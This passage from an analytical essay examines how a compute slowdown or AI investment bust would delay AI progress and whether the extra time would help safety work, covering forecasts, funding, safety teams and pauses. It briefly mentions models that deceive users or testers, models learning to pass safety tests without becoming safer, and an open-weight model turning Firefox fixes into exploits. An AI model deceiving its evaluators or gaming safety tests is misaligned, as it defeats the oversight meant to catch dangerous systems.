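The paper's main projection concerns a planned slowdown, not a crash. It uses OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, as the news site The Information reported them in September 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI models would reach 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. They would reach 80 percent reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

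The delay is longer at 80 percent reliability because models reach a given horizon later at that level, so more of the remaining progress happens after compute growth has slowed.

The planned slowdown would have mainly financial causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data is technically feasible until around 2030.

Whitfill and colleagues do not appear to have published an updated projection, and both of their inputs have changed. OpenAI has since committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Time horizons have also grown much faster than the seven-month doubling time behind the 2029 date. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), which measures time horizons, found that they doubled every 131 days since 2023 on its newer set of tasks, compared with 165 days on the old one. In AI Futures Project's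 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

The model does not fully explain this acceleration. In OpenAI's data up to 2025, R&D compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so if R&D's share of that compute stayed constant, the horizon should have doubled about every six months.

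Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, may account for some of the difference. As long as it used little compute, developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

### The delay from a temporary slowdown

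If AI progress runs at half its normal speed for two years, developers make one year's worth of progress and lose one year. If it runs at three-quarters speed for two years, they lose six months.

Suppose the best models have a 16-hour horizon that normally doubles every four months, and that the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon has to double 3.4 times, which normally takes 13.5 months. If a slowdown halves the speed of progress for two years, each doubling takes eight months, so the horizon doubles three times in that period, to 128 hours. Progress then returns to normal, and the remaining 0.4 doublings take another month and a half. The models reach the target after 25.5 months, a year late.

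| Target | Normal speed | Half speed for two years | Half speed permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 4 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 13.5 months | 25.5 months | 27 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 28 months | 40 months | 56 months |

The temporary compute slowdown delays a target by at most a year, however distant the target is. The permanent slowdown doubles the wait for every target, which is how Whitfill and colleagues get delays of several years.

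The 16-hour starting point is uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modeling mistake had just lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Such errors affect the arrival date more than the delay. If the true starting point is 8 hours, the models reach 167 hours four months later than they would from 16 hours, with or without the slowdown, so the delay is still a year. If it is 32 hours, they reach 167 hours before the slowdown ends, and the delay is 9.5 months.

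Halving the growth of compute for two years would take a severe bust. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and bought 60 of them in the past year, which is consistent with 2.5-fold annual growth. If companies buy 60 more in each of the next two years, the total will reach 220 units, compared with 250 at exactly half the normal growth rate and 625 at the full rate. Because chips improve, buying the same amount of compute each year would mean cutting spending by about a third every year.

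A milder bust would cause a shorter delay. Suppose all buyers cut capital spending by 20 percent in 2027 instead of raising it by 25 percent, as the companies that Moody's tracks might if they lost all outside money. The world would have 171 units after a year instead of 212. At the normal growth rate, that gap equals just under three months of growth. This delay would be noticeable, unlike the direct effect of most state limits on data centers, but far shorter than the delays in the projection.

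### Whether researchers can replace compute

These calculations assume that researchers cannot make up for missing compute, but they might be able to, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is zero, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions. If σ is above 1, more of either can largely make up for a lack of the other.

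Suppose research labor grows tenfold, perhaps because AI systems do most of the work, while compute stays the same. If labor and compute matter equally at first, effective research effort changes as follows.

| σ | Research effort after labor grows tenfold |
|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times |

When σ is 0.5, even unlimited labor could only double the effort, because experiments would become the bottleneck.

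Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behavior of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first version of their analysis, they estimated it from how far the companies shifted from researchers to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers could replace much of the compute.

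The second version counts experiments close to the size of the best models instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the models grew faster than compute prices fell. The companies still spent a rising share of their money on compute, which suggests they could not do without large experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

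The two versions imply opposite answers, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right. They had only 27 annual observations, and they assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI instead used 90 percent of its R&D compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

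Research on the sources of past algorithmic progress gives more reason to think that compute matters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without many of the period's innovations and found that these together produced less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Including other studies' estimates for innovations they had not tested brought the total gain to less than a hundredfold.

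Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023 gives a ratio in the hundreds. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. That balance also helps mainly in large models.

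If this is right, a developer with too little compute gains less from each new idea. It may also overlook the best ideas, because they look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow progress in algorithms.

The extrapolation is long, since the study's largest models had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the study stops before the recent growth of reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, found that scale-dependent gains were negligible. But it relied on historical models, and later models tended to be larger, so the effects of time and scale are hard to separate.

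Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. In a long shortage, they would have reason to look for methods that suit small models, as university laboratories already do. Such a search seems more likely to help in a shortage of many years than in one of a year or two, because redirecting research takes time.

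### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could increase research labor far faster than hiring can. But they run on chips, so a compute shortage limits how many a developer can use.

The developers report large gains from using AI in research. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, and its engineers now add roughly eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In one comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

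These figures do not show how much faster algorithms improve. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and writing more code does not necessarily produce more discoveries. METR's survey of technical workers found smaller self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI's figure shows that its staff use AI much more, but the share may have started out tiny. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also rated how far AI automates 378 categories of its model research, but published only totals.

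Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help with research is enough to speed up progress without any growth in compute or human staff. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their calibration, making algorithms 1 percent more efficient raises the score by about 0.065 points. If each full point made research 15 percent more productive, that 0.065-point gain would be enough to produce another 1 percent improvement, and the process could sustain itself.

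Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rises by about 9 percent per point, based on a fourfold gain over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about ninefold, and they think even fourfold is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, productivity rises by only about 4 percent per point.

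Below the threshold, this feedback can also make a compute slowdown worse. A developer with less compute trains weaker models, which contribute less to its research. At a benefit of 9 percent per point, each 1 percent of lost efficiency eventually leads to a further loss of 0.6 percent, then about 0.35 percent, and so on. But the benefit per point seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that progress will soon become self-sustaining.

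In one of METR's experiments, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than it does for human researchers. This suggests that more agents would not have helped much.

Tadepalli's model is more favorable to self-sustaining progress. It distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute, and both must improve fast enough. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and progress kept accelerating with fixed compute in 49 percent of the runs, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The model shows that AI labor might grow fast enough, but it leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't show that developers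 could do without new chips.

### How the delay shrinks

Based on the work of Whitfill and colleagues, Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to compute. He considers a software share anywhere from 31 to 71 percent plausible. If compute growth halves while software improves as fast as before, horizon growth falls by 27 percent. Over two years this causes a delay of 6.5 months, compared with 12 months if horizon growth also halved.

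AI researchers could shorten the delay further. The next table assumes that they speed up algorithmic progress by the same amount with or without the slowdown.

| Algorithmic progress | Delay from two years of halved compute growth |
|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 12 months |
| Continues at today's rate | 6.5 months |
| Twice today's rate | 4.4 months |
| Five times today's rate | 2.3 months |
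| Ten times today's rate | 1.3 months |

AI researchers could also hide the delay if they made algorithms improve about 60 percent faster. That would offset halved compute growth and keep time horizons on their old trend, so people might conclude that the slowdown had made no difference. Without the slowdown, however, the same AI researchers would have pushed progress above the old trend, and dangerous capabilities would have arrived about five months earlier.

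### Moving compute from customers to research

A developer can also protect its research by serving fewer customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats compute as divided among capability research, safety research and customers, so adding to capability research means taking from the other two. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes a split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, which is close to OpenAI's split in 2025.

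If a developer raises the share of its compute that goes to R&D from 50 to 75 percent, it gets 50 percent more R&D compute without buying any chips. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that equals about five months of new construction. Raising the share from 50 to 100 percent would equal nine months. The developer can do this only once, so it can offset a short slowdown much better than a permanent one.

If OpenAI halved the compute available to customers and its revenue fell in proportion, it would lose about $25 billion a year when it most needed money. It could raise prices to recover some of that, but investors who already doubted its revenue might refuse to cover the rest.

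A bust could reduce research compute at some developers and increase it at others. A developer short of cash might cut research first and keep serving its paying customers, because research earns nothing in the short run and a developer can cancel a training run much faster than a cloud company can cancel a data center. If customers left as well, cloud companies would rent out their idle chips cheaply, and a developer with cash reserves could then do more research than before the crash.

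Developers can also move compute within R&D. If final training runs use a tenth of R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, a developer could stop its experiments and train one model with up to ten times the compute. With γ at 0.45, that model's horizon would be 2.8 times as long, equal to about six months of progress if horizons double every four months. The developer would then find fewer new methods for later models.

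### When a slowdown leaves a compute overhang

A compute overhang is usable compute that builds up while something holds back AI training, so progress can jump when the restraint ends. Whether a slowdown creates one depends on whether companies keep making chips.

| What stops | What builds up | What happens afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cancel chip orders | No chips, though some powered buildings may stand empty | Compute grows again from a lower level |
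| Data centers lack power or permits | Chips in storage | Compute jumps when the sites open |
| Rules limit training but allow other uses | All new chips, running for customers | Developers can move them to training at once |

If an investment bust stopped chip production for a year, the factories would survive and could return to their old output fairly quickly, but they could not make up the lost production unless they had spare capacity.

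Suppose instead that power shortages keep new chips in storage while factories continue to make them. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a developer that starts with 100 units has 250 after a year but can run only 100. When electricity arrives, usable compute jumps to 250, the level it would have reached without the shortage. The developer has still missed a year of experiments on the stored chips. But in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms also catch up within months, because the improvements that researchers missed are still there to find, so little of the delay would last.

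In practice the overhang from a power shortage would probably be smaller. Few companies would keep buying chips they could not plug in, and chipmakers would soon cut production or sell elsewhere. Stored chips would also become outdated, and after two years a developer might prefer to fill its limited sites with newer ones.

A ban on training large models would leave the largest overhang, because companies could keep buying chips to serve customers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a related problem, the growth of compute while governments negotiate limits on AI, and assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, companies would have 16 times as much compute at the end of a two-year ban as at the start.

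A bust and a permit pause can cause different delays even if they idle the same amount of compute. The bust's delay is more likely to last, while developers can recover much of the time lost to a pause if chip production continues.

### Why forecasters disagree about the delay

Some forecasters expect even a serious financial crisis to delay dangerous AI only modestly, while Whitfill and colleagues find that slower compute growth could cause delays of many years. Part of the disagreement is about how far away dangerous AI is. If progress permanently runs at half speed, someone who thought dangerous AI was two years away would expect a two-year delay, while someone who thought it was ten years away would expect a ten-year delay.

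Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. On that timeline, a crash in 2027 would have little time to slow progress. In a simple model by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, AI carries out 99 percent of AI research by about 2032, which leaves several more years in which scarce compute could cause delays.

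The forecast date also depends on how the target is defined. Kokotajlo used to think that an AI system able to automate coding at an AI company would need a three-year time horizon at 80 percent reliability. AI Futures Project reports that he lowered this to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. At a four-month doubling time, the change brings the milestone forward by about six months, which is as much time as a year of progress at half speed would lose.

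The other disagreement is about how progress responds to compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, research continues even if compute stops growing, and better models speed it up. The paper assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. It also assumes that, with the same compute, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field does research ten times as fast as AI that can only automate coding. It does not measure either number.

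With those numbers, AI takes about 18 months to get from automating coding to surpassing human scientists. Halving the growth rate of compute adds only about 4.5 months, and stopping that growth adds a little over a year. If progress were instead proportional to compute growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate would add 18 months and stopping growth would eventually end progress.

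Because of this difference, the timing of a shock could matter as much as its size. A bust before AI can do most AI research would probably cause a delay fairly close to the proportional one, because experiments still seem to limit progress. The same bust two years later might delay progress by only a few months. Most forecasters consider a sudden acceleration possible but unlikely in the near term. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent.

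A slowdown in compute would be the best test of these models. If R&D compute grew half as fast for a year and time horizons kept doubling every four months, it would be hard to defend the assumption that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. METR would first need enough long tasks to distinguish a 30-hour horizon from a 100-hour one.

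## Whether the added time lowers catastrophic risk

A year's delay lowers catastrophic risk only if people are better prepared when dangerous AI arrives. They might know how to detect a misaligned system, or have a law that lets someone stop a reckless developer. If the slump that slows AI also stops the research and lawmaking this requires, people will face the same danger a year later without being better prepared.

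### Calendar time and useful time

The delay is calendar time, but useful time is the extra safety work completed before dangerous AI arrives, counted in years of work at the normal pace. If AI progress runs at half speed for two years, developers end up one year behind where they would have been, and safety researchers gain one year if they keep working at their normal pace. If safety researchers also slow down, they lose some or all of that gain.

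| Pace of safety work during the two years | Useful time |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1 year gained |
| Three-quarters | 6 months gained |
| Half | none |
| One-quarter | 6 months lost |

Safety work can therefore shrink quite a lot before the delay becomes useless, and so can the compute that safety researchers use. If a developer gives them 5 percent of its total compute and that total grows 2.5-fold annually, it rises from 100 units to 250 in a year, and the safety researchers get as much computing as 8 units can do in that year. At half the growth rate, the same rise takes two years and they get about twice as much. If progress is proportional to compute growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the developer would have to cut the safety share by more than half before the delay left those researchers with less computing in total.

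However, a slump that starts soon adds time while models are still fairly weak. Over two years at half speed, the best models might go from a 16-hour time horizon to 128 hours. Researchers get two years with models in that range instead of one, but no extra time with stronger models. Grace lists the related objection that safety work may go best just before developers build something dangerous, so slowing AI early gains little. This applies more to studying whether a model would deceive its testers, which requires a model capable of it, than to protecting data centers from spies, which companies can start at any time.

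### What people could do with an extra year

Later researchers can build on most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If someone invents a test that exposes deceptive models, others can still use it after she loses her job. Slower progress could also help evaluators catch up by giving METR time to write longer tasks before models become too capable for them. A regulator could use the year to hire engineers and close loopholes in its first rules.

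Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that American government has been losing competence for decades, so a delay of five or ten years would leave a weaker government in charge when powerful AI arrived. He says people who want to buy time have not explained why slower development would lead to better decisions. He would rather repair institutions directly, since nobody knows when such AI will arrive or when government will improve. He sees no good reason to expect powerful AI soon, but if he did, he would want it to come earlier, before government declined further.

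His main evidence is his own ranking of past administrations, which many readers would dispute. Even if he is right, one year would hardly change a government's general competence. It could be long enough for a particular law to pass or a different president to take office, but nobody can say in advance whether that president would handle AI better.

In a forum debate about the essay, one reader objected that most people who want to buy time want it for technical research. The reader added that technical progress tends to accumulate over any period, whereas institution-building does not. This seems right, since an election can undo a regulator's work but not a research result, and it makes the technical case for a delay more dependable than the institutional one.

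Other readers doubted that a solution was near. One thought that even 100 years of work would probably not be enough, while another thought the field's recent progress was consistent with success within a century. A one-year delay would provide only 1 percent of the time needed if the work takes a century, but it could prevent a catastrophe if researchers need three years and have two. Even without a full solution, a delay could help by giving people more time to learn from small AI failures before larger ones became possible.

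### Safety money in a downturn

Much of the money for AI safety comes from technology fortunes. One of the largest belongs to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's assets lost almost half their value in 2022, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Yet its grants rose that year from roughly $400 million to more than $650 million, and it expanded its giving on long-term risks such as AI. It gave less than planned to global health charities and dropped its target of tripling its 2021 grants by 2025.

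That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and funds much AI-safety work. In mid-2022 his wealth was about $24 billion, nearly half of the money available to the movement, according to *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*. When his foundation stopped paying, its grantees turned to Open Philanthropy, which paused most new grants for work on long-term risks for about a month while it decided how selective to be.

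A foundation with $10 billion that gives away $500 million a year can lose half its wealth and still have ten years of grants left, but a donor whose fortune disappears can leave grantees with nothing within weeks. Safety funding in a bust would therefore depend on both how far share prices fell and how much of their wealth the main donors lost.

Donors now depend more on AI companies. By one rough estimate, philanthropists will give AI-safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion in 2026, three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna have moved their stake into a nonprofit, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

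Far more may come from Anthropic's own shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were worth $156 billion on its first day of trading. Two trading days later they were worth $144 billion. By early December, with the shares 45 percent above their listing price, they would have been worth almost $200 billion. The founders have also promised 80 percent of their own shares but can revoke those pledges. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to keep some of theirs until November. If the shares crashed over the winter, donors would have had little chance to sell first.

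Much of this money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But even if the $156 billion fell by 80 percent and AI-safety groups received only 5 percent of the remainder, they would still get about $1.6 billion, as much as they now receive in a year. A crash might therefore reduce safety groups' expected funding more than their current funding. It would most hurt groups that had hired staff in expectation of a windfall.

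Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, predicted that funding would fall noticeably after a crash, though probably less than it did in 2023. He noted that some donors hold AI shares on purpose, so that they have more money if AI advances quickly and less if it doesn't. This makes sense for a donor who thinks fast progress is more dangerous, but it also leaves less money to make use of the extra time when a bust slows AI down.

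One reader urged donors to sell their AI shares, because owning them creates a conflict of interest for anyone who might want to stop AI development. Todd shared some of that concern but replied that selling would not fully protect safety funding, since other investments would probably fall in the same crash. Another reader suggested holding assets that gain value when AI shares fall. Donors would then have more to spend during a slump, so more of the delay could be used for safety work.

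### Safety teams when companies cut costs

A company short of money may cut its safety staff early, because safety work rarely brings in revenue. Twitter eliminated most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, when it laid off about half its workforce. Microsoft closed an AI ethics team during a round of 10,000 job cuts in early 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Both teams worked mainly on problems such as bias in existing products, so these cuts are imperfect evidence of how a team that studies catastrophic risk would fare. Leading AI developers have mostly grown since they set up such teams, so it is unclear whether they would keep them through a long slump.

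Safety teams can also lose resources in a boom. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, meant to find ways to control AI more capable than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, while the company was growing fast. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Any estimate of the safety work lost in a slump should therefore allow for cuts that would have happened anyway.

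Anthropic now has public shareholders to satisfy. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. A falling share price would make that commitment harder to keep.

A slump might also help safety research. Some AI researchers who lost their jobs could move into safety work, and cheap computing would let universities run larger experiments. But *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* raises the concern that cheap computing would also help capability researchers. Without investors demanding new products, some of them would be free to look for more efficient kinds of AI. If they succeeded, the delay would be shorter.

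### Credibility after a bust

After a crash, the public may conclude that warnings about AI were part of the hype. Todd expects some people to dismiss safety advocates as alarmists who fell for a bubble, and thinks new policies would be harder to pass for some years. He does not think this reaction would be rational. A 50 percent fall in AI shares might push his AI forecasts back by a couple of years, but it would hardly change his view of how much to spend on safety.

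Some of this dismissal has already begun without a crash. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists. After a bust, opponents of regulation could add that the predicted technology had never arrived.

Another forum essay considers a new AI winter, in which developers run out of money around 2030 before they have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The essay questions whether safety advocates could use the extra time if they had lost credibility and influence, since opponents would use each failed prediction against the whole field. It also doubts that a winter would end the danger, because companies founded to build AGI would keep trying, and the winter might only delay AGI from 2030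 to 2040. The essay still advises people to work as if AGI could arrive by 2030.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects a burst bubble to have similar effects. It predicts that people would treat talk of AGI risk as sales talk, many funders would leave, and fewer talented young people would enter the field. It advises safety researchers to point to harm that AI already does, work with people who study AI ethics, and criticize companies that exaggerated. It also sees a large benefit in researchers having more time than they thought if large language models (LLMs) are not a path to AGI.

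That benefit depends on why the bubble burst. The essay concedes that AI could transform the economy while its makers fail to profit from it, for example because cheap rivals copy their models. AI companies' shares could then crash while the technology was still improving quickly. This autumn's sell-off had more to do with debt, interest rates and data centers than with any evidence that AI had stopped improving. In a bust like that, safety advocates could lose their credibility and gain little time, which is close to the worst outcome for them.

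Some replies to the essay disputed that progress was ending or that the bubble would burst soon. One reader calculated that a burst bubble might leave the models of 2031 with a third of the training compute they would otherwise have, a delay of about 14 months at 2.5-fold annual growth. Google and other survivors could also hire the failed companies' researchers and take over their nearly finished data centers. The essayist gave this reader's scenario of continued scaling a chance of perhaps 20 percent. Another reader noted that OpenAI's revenue had grown about 3.5-fold in a year and Anthropic's about ninefold.

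Safety advocates who never claimed that AGI was imminent have less credibility to lose after a crash. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, complains that loud predictions of doom have drowned out calmer ones. He still wants much more work on AI safety, and says that even 10 or 20 years would not be much time. In another forum thread, a reader argued that a 10 percent chance of transformative AI this decade would justify current safety work. By that reasoning, someone who lowered their estimate from 40 to 10 percent after a crash could still support the same safety budget.

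A bust can make some kinds of legislation more urgent, even as others lose urgency. In July 2002, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a strict law on corporate accounting, nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy. Congress also passed a major financial reform after the 2008 crisis. Both laws dealt with the abuses that had just cost people money. An AI bust would probably lead to similar laws on accounting and debt, but legislators would still need a separate reason to require tests for dangerous capabilities.

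*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* is more hopeful. It argues that after a crash, AI companies would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against them, and a broad movement could then restrict them. One reader replied that stronger companies would buy the failing ones, people would keep using AI, and only investors would be outraged. The writer answered that artists, privacy campaigners and families targeted by deepfakes were already angry. A crash might well weaken the companies, but that would help reduce catastrophic risk only if their opponents asked for rules that address it.

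### A planned pause and a slump

A planned pause can set conditions for resuming, such as passing a safety test, but a slump ends when money returns, whether or not AI has become safer. Two hypothetical slowdowns illustrate how much this could matter. Each halves the speed of AI progress for two years and so delays dangerous AI by a year.

The first comes from a credit crunch. Lenders stop refinancing AI companies, donors become cautious and developers cut some of their safety staff, so safety work runs at 70 percent of its normal pace. The second comes from a law that limits how fast developers may add training compute. The law also requires them to spend more on safety and let in outside evaluators, so safety work runs at 120 percent of its normal pace. The limit stays in place until developers can show that their tests reliably detect a misaligned model.

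| | Credit crunch | Law with safety conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after two years | 12 months | 12 months |
| Assumed pace of safety work | 70% | 120% |
| Useful time | about 5 months | about 17 months |
| What ends it | Lenders return | Developers meet the conditions |
| If researchers need 18 extra months | Progress resumes without the tests | The limit lasts about two months longer |

The 12-month difference in useful time comes entirely from the assumed pace of safety work. If donors and developers protected their safety budgets during the crunch, and the law led only to more paperwork, each slowdown would provide 12 months of useful time. The condition for resuming would still matter, because only it could extend the slowdown if researchers needed longer.

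The law could also fail in ways that a crunch could not. Legislators might choose a test that models can learn to pass without becoming safer, or declare the conditions met because an election was near. Landau-Taylor argues that if campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, the government will develop AI for the military instead of halting it through regulation. The law would bind only developers within its reach, and chips could accumulate while it was in force.

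Unlike a credit crunch, which can happen without anyone's consent, a law requiring a pause would need a majority that took catastrophic risk seriously. A country with that majority would probably be doing other things to reduce the risk, so some of the law's apparent advantage over a credit crunch would come from the political support that made it possible. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That would also be a planned pause, but it depends on a way to check that every developer is complying.

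A slump could make a planned pause easier to introduce. Developers would have less reason to fight a rule requiring them to pass safety tests before expanding their training compute if they could not afford to expand anyway, and the rule would already be in force when investors returned. But legislators would have to act during the slump, when the danger seemed least urgent.

### Adapting rules written for other reasons

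Voters who limit data centers because of electricity bills may still give officials powers useful against catastrophic risk. A state that issues permits can learn who is building a large site and refuse to let it open. Its legislature could also require the owner to report how many chips it runs, protect AI models from theft, and admit inspectors.

An agency usually grants a permit before construction, but a developer may decide years later to train a dangerous model at the site. To prevent that, the state would need a license that it could review or withdraw while the data center was running. State environmental officials know about air pollution and stormwater, not deceptive AI, so they would need help from specialists. Even with these changes, a developer could train its riskiest models in another state.

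Rules on jobs are harder to adapt to catastrophic risk. California's law against dismissals decided solely by AI may make employers keep better records of how they use AI, but those records would not show whether a model could help someone design a pathogen. A rule that makes developers pay for harm their products cause would cover more kinds of risk, though a company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose costs exceed its own value.

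The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would require government approval of AI products and protect jobs and local communities. But in negotiations, legislators could keep the protections that most voters want and drop the approval requirement.

The limits on data centers could also disappear once companies resolve the complaint that led to them. If a state blocks new sites to keep electricity bills down, it has no reason to continue after developers agree to pay for new power plants. Safety advocates would have to get their conditions into the law before that agreement, while developers still need the state to let them build.

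## How a slowdown shifts the balance between risks

Even a delay that safety researchers use well gives criminals more time with the AI models they already have. The case for an economic brake therefore rests on its fifth premise, that no other risk grows by as much as the delay reduces the risk from AI scaling. Whether that premise holds depends partly on what causes the slowdown.

### Three slowdowns and four sources of risk

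The table compares an investment bust, a financial crisis that ends in a government rescue, and data center restrictions imposed only in the United States. Each entry gives the likely change in risk relative to no slowdown.

| Source of risk | Investment bust | Crisis, then state rescue | Restrictions in one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Probably lower: the most capable systems arrive later | About the same: money returns quickly | Slightly lower, unless a more reckless rival takes the lead |
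| Misuse | Unclear: longer exposure to current models, but attackers' tools improve more slowly | About the same | Slightly higher: foreign models catch up |
| Accidents | Unclear: less testing, but slower deployment | Depends on the conditions attached to the aid | About the same |
| Structural | Higher: mergers and more military work | Higher: the state gains control over developers | Higher if rivals keep building |

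Nobody has observed a long slowdown in frontier AI, so most of these entries are conjecture. The evidence is better on how far freely available models lag behind the best ones, and on what happens to Chinese AI companies when share prices collapse.

### Misalignment

A severe two-year bust could delay the most capable AI systems, which would probably be the hardest to control, by up to a year. The estimated delay comes from models of AI progress, but the claim that it would reduce risk is conjecture.

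A bust could also push developers to release models before testing them properly. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in cash and spends $5 billion a month more than it earns, so its cash will last six months. If a test suggests that its new model deceives users, the developer would use up half its cash during a three-month investigation. Investors would probably cover that cost in a boom, but in a bust the managers might release the model and hope to fix it later.

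Even so, the delay probably lowers misalignment risk by more than early releases raise it. The rushed model would be weaker than the one the developer could have built with more money, so people would have a better chance of regaining control of it. Its failures might also serve as a warning before stronger systems arrived. The danger would be greater if the developer used the untested model for its own research, where a hidden flaw could affect the design of later models.

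A rescue would restore funding and remove most of the delay. The government could require safety tests in return, but if it had acted to stay ahead of China, it would also want quick results. Restrictions in the United States alone would slow American developers, but the first dangerous system might then come from another country.

### Misuse and the open-weight gap

Attackers would still have existing AI models during a slowdown. When programmers publish a security fix, they also reveal the flaw, and attackers can exploit it until users install the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

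GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. Users can remove its safeguards, and its developer, Z.ai, cannot monitor or recall the copies. The developer of a closed model can block a user or withdraw the model.

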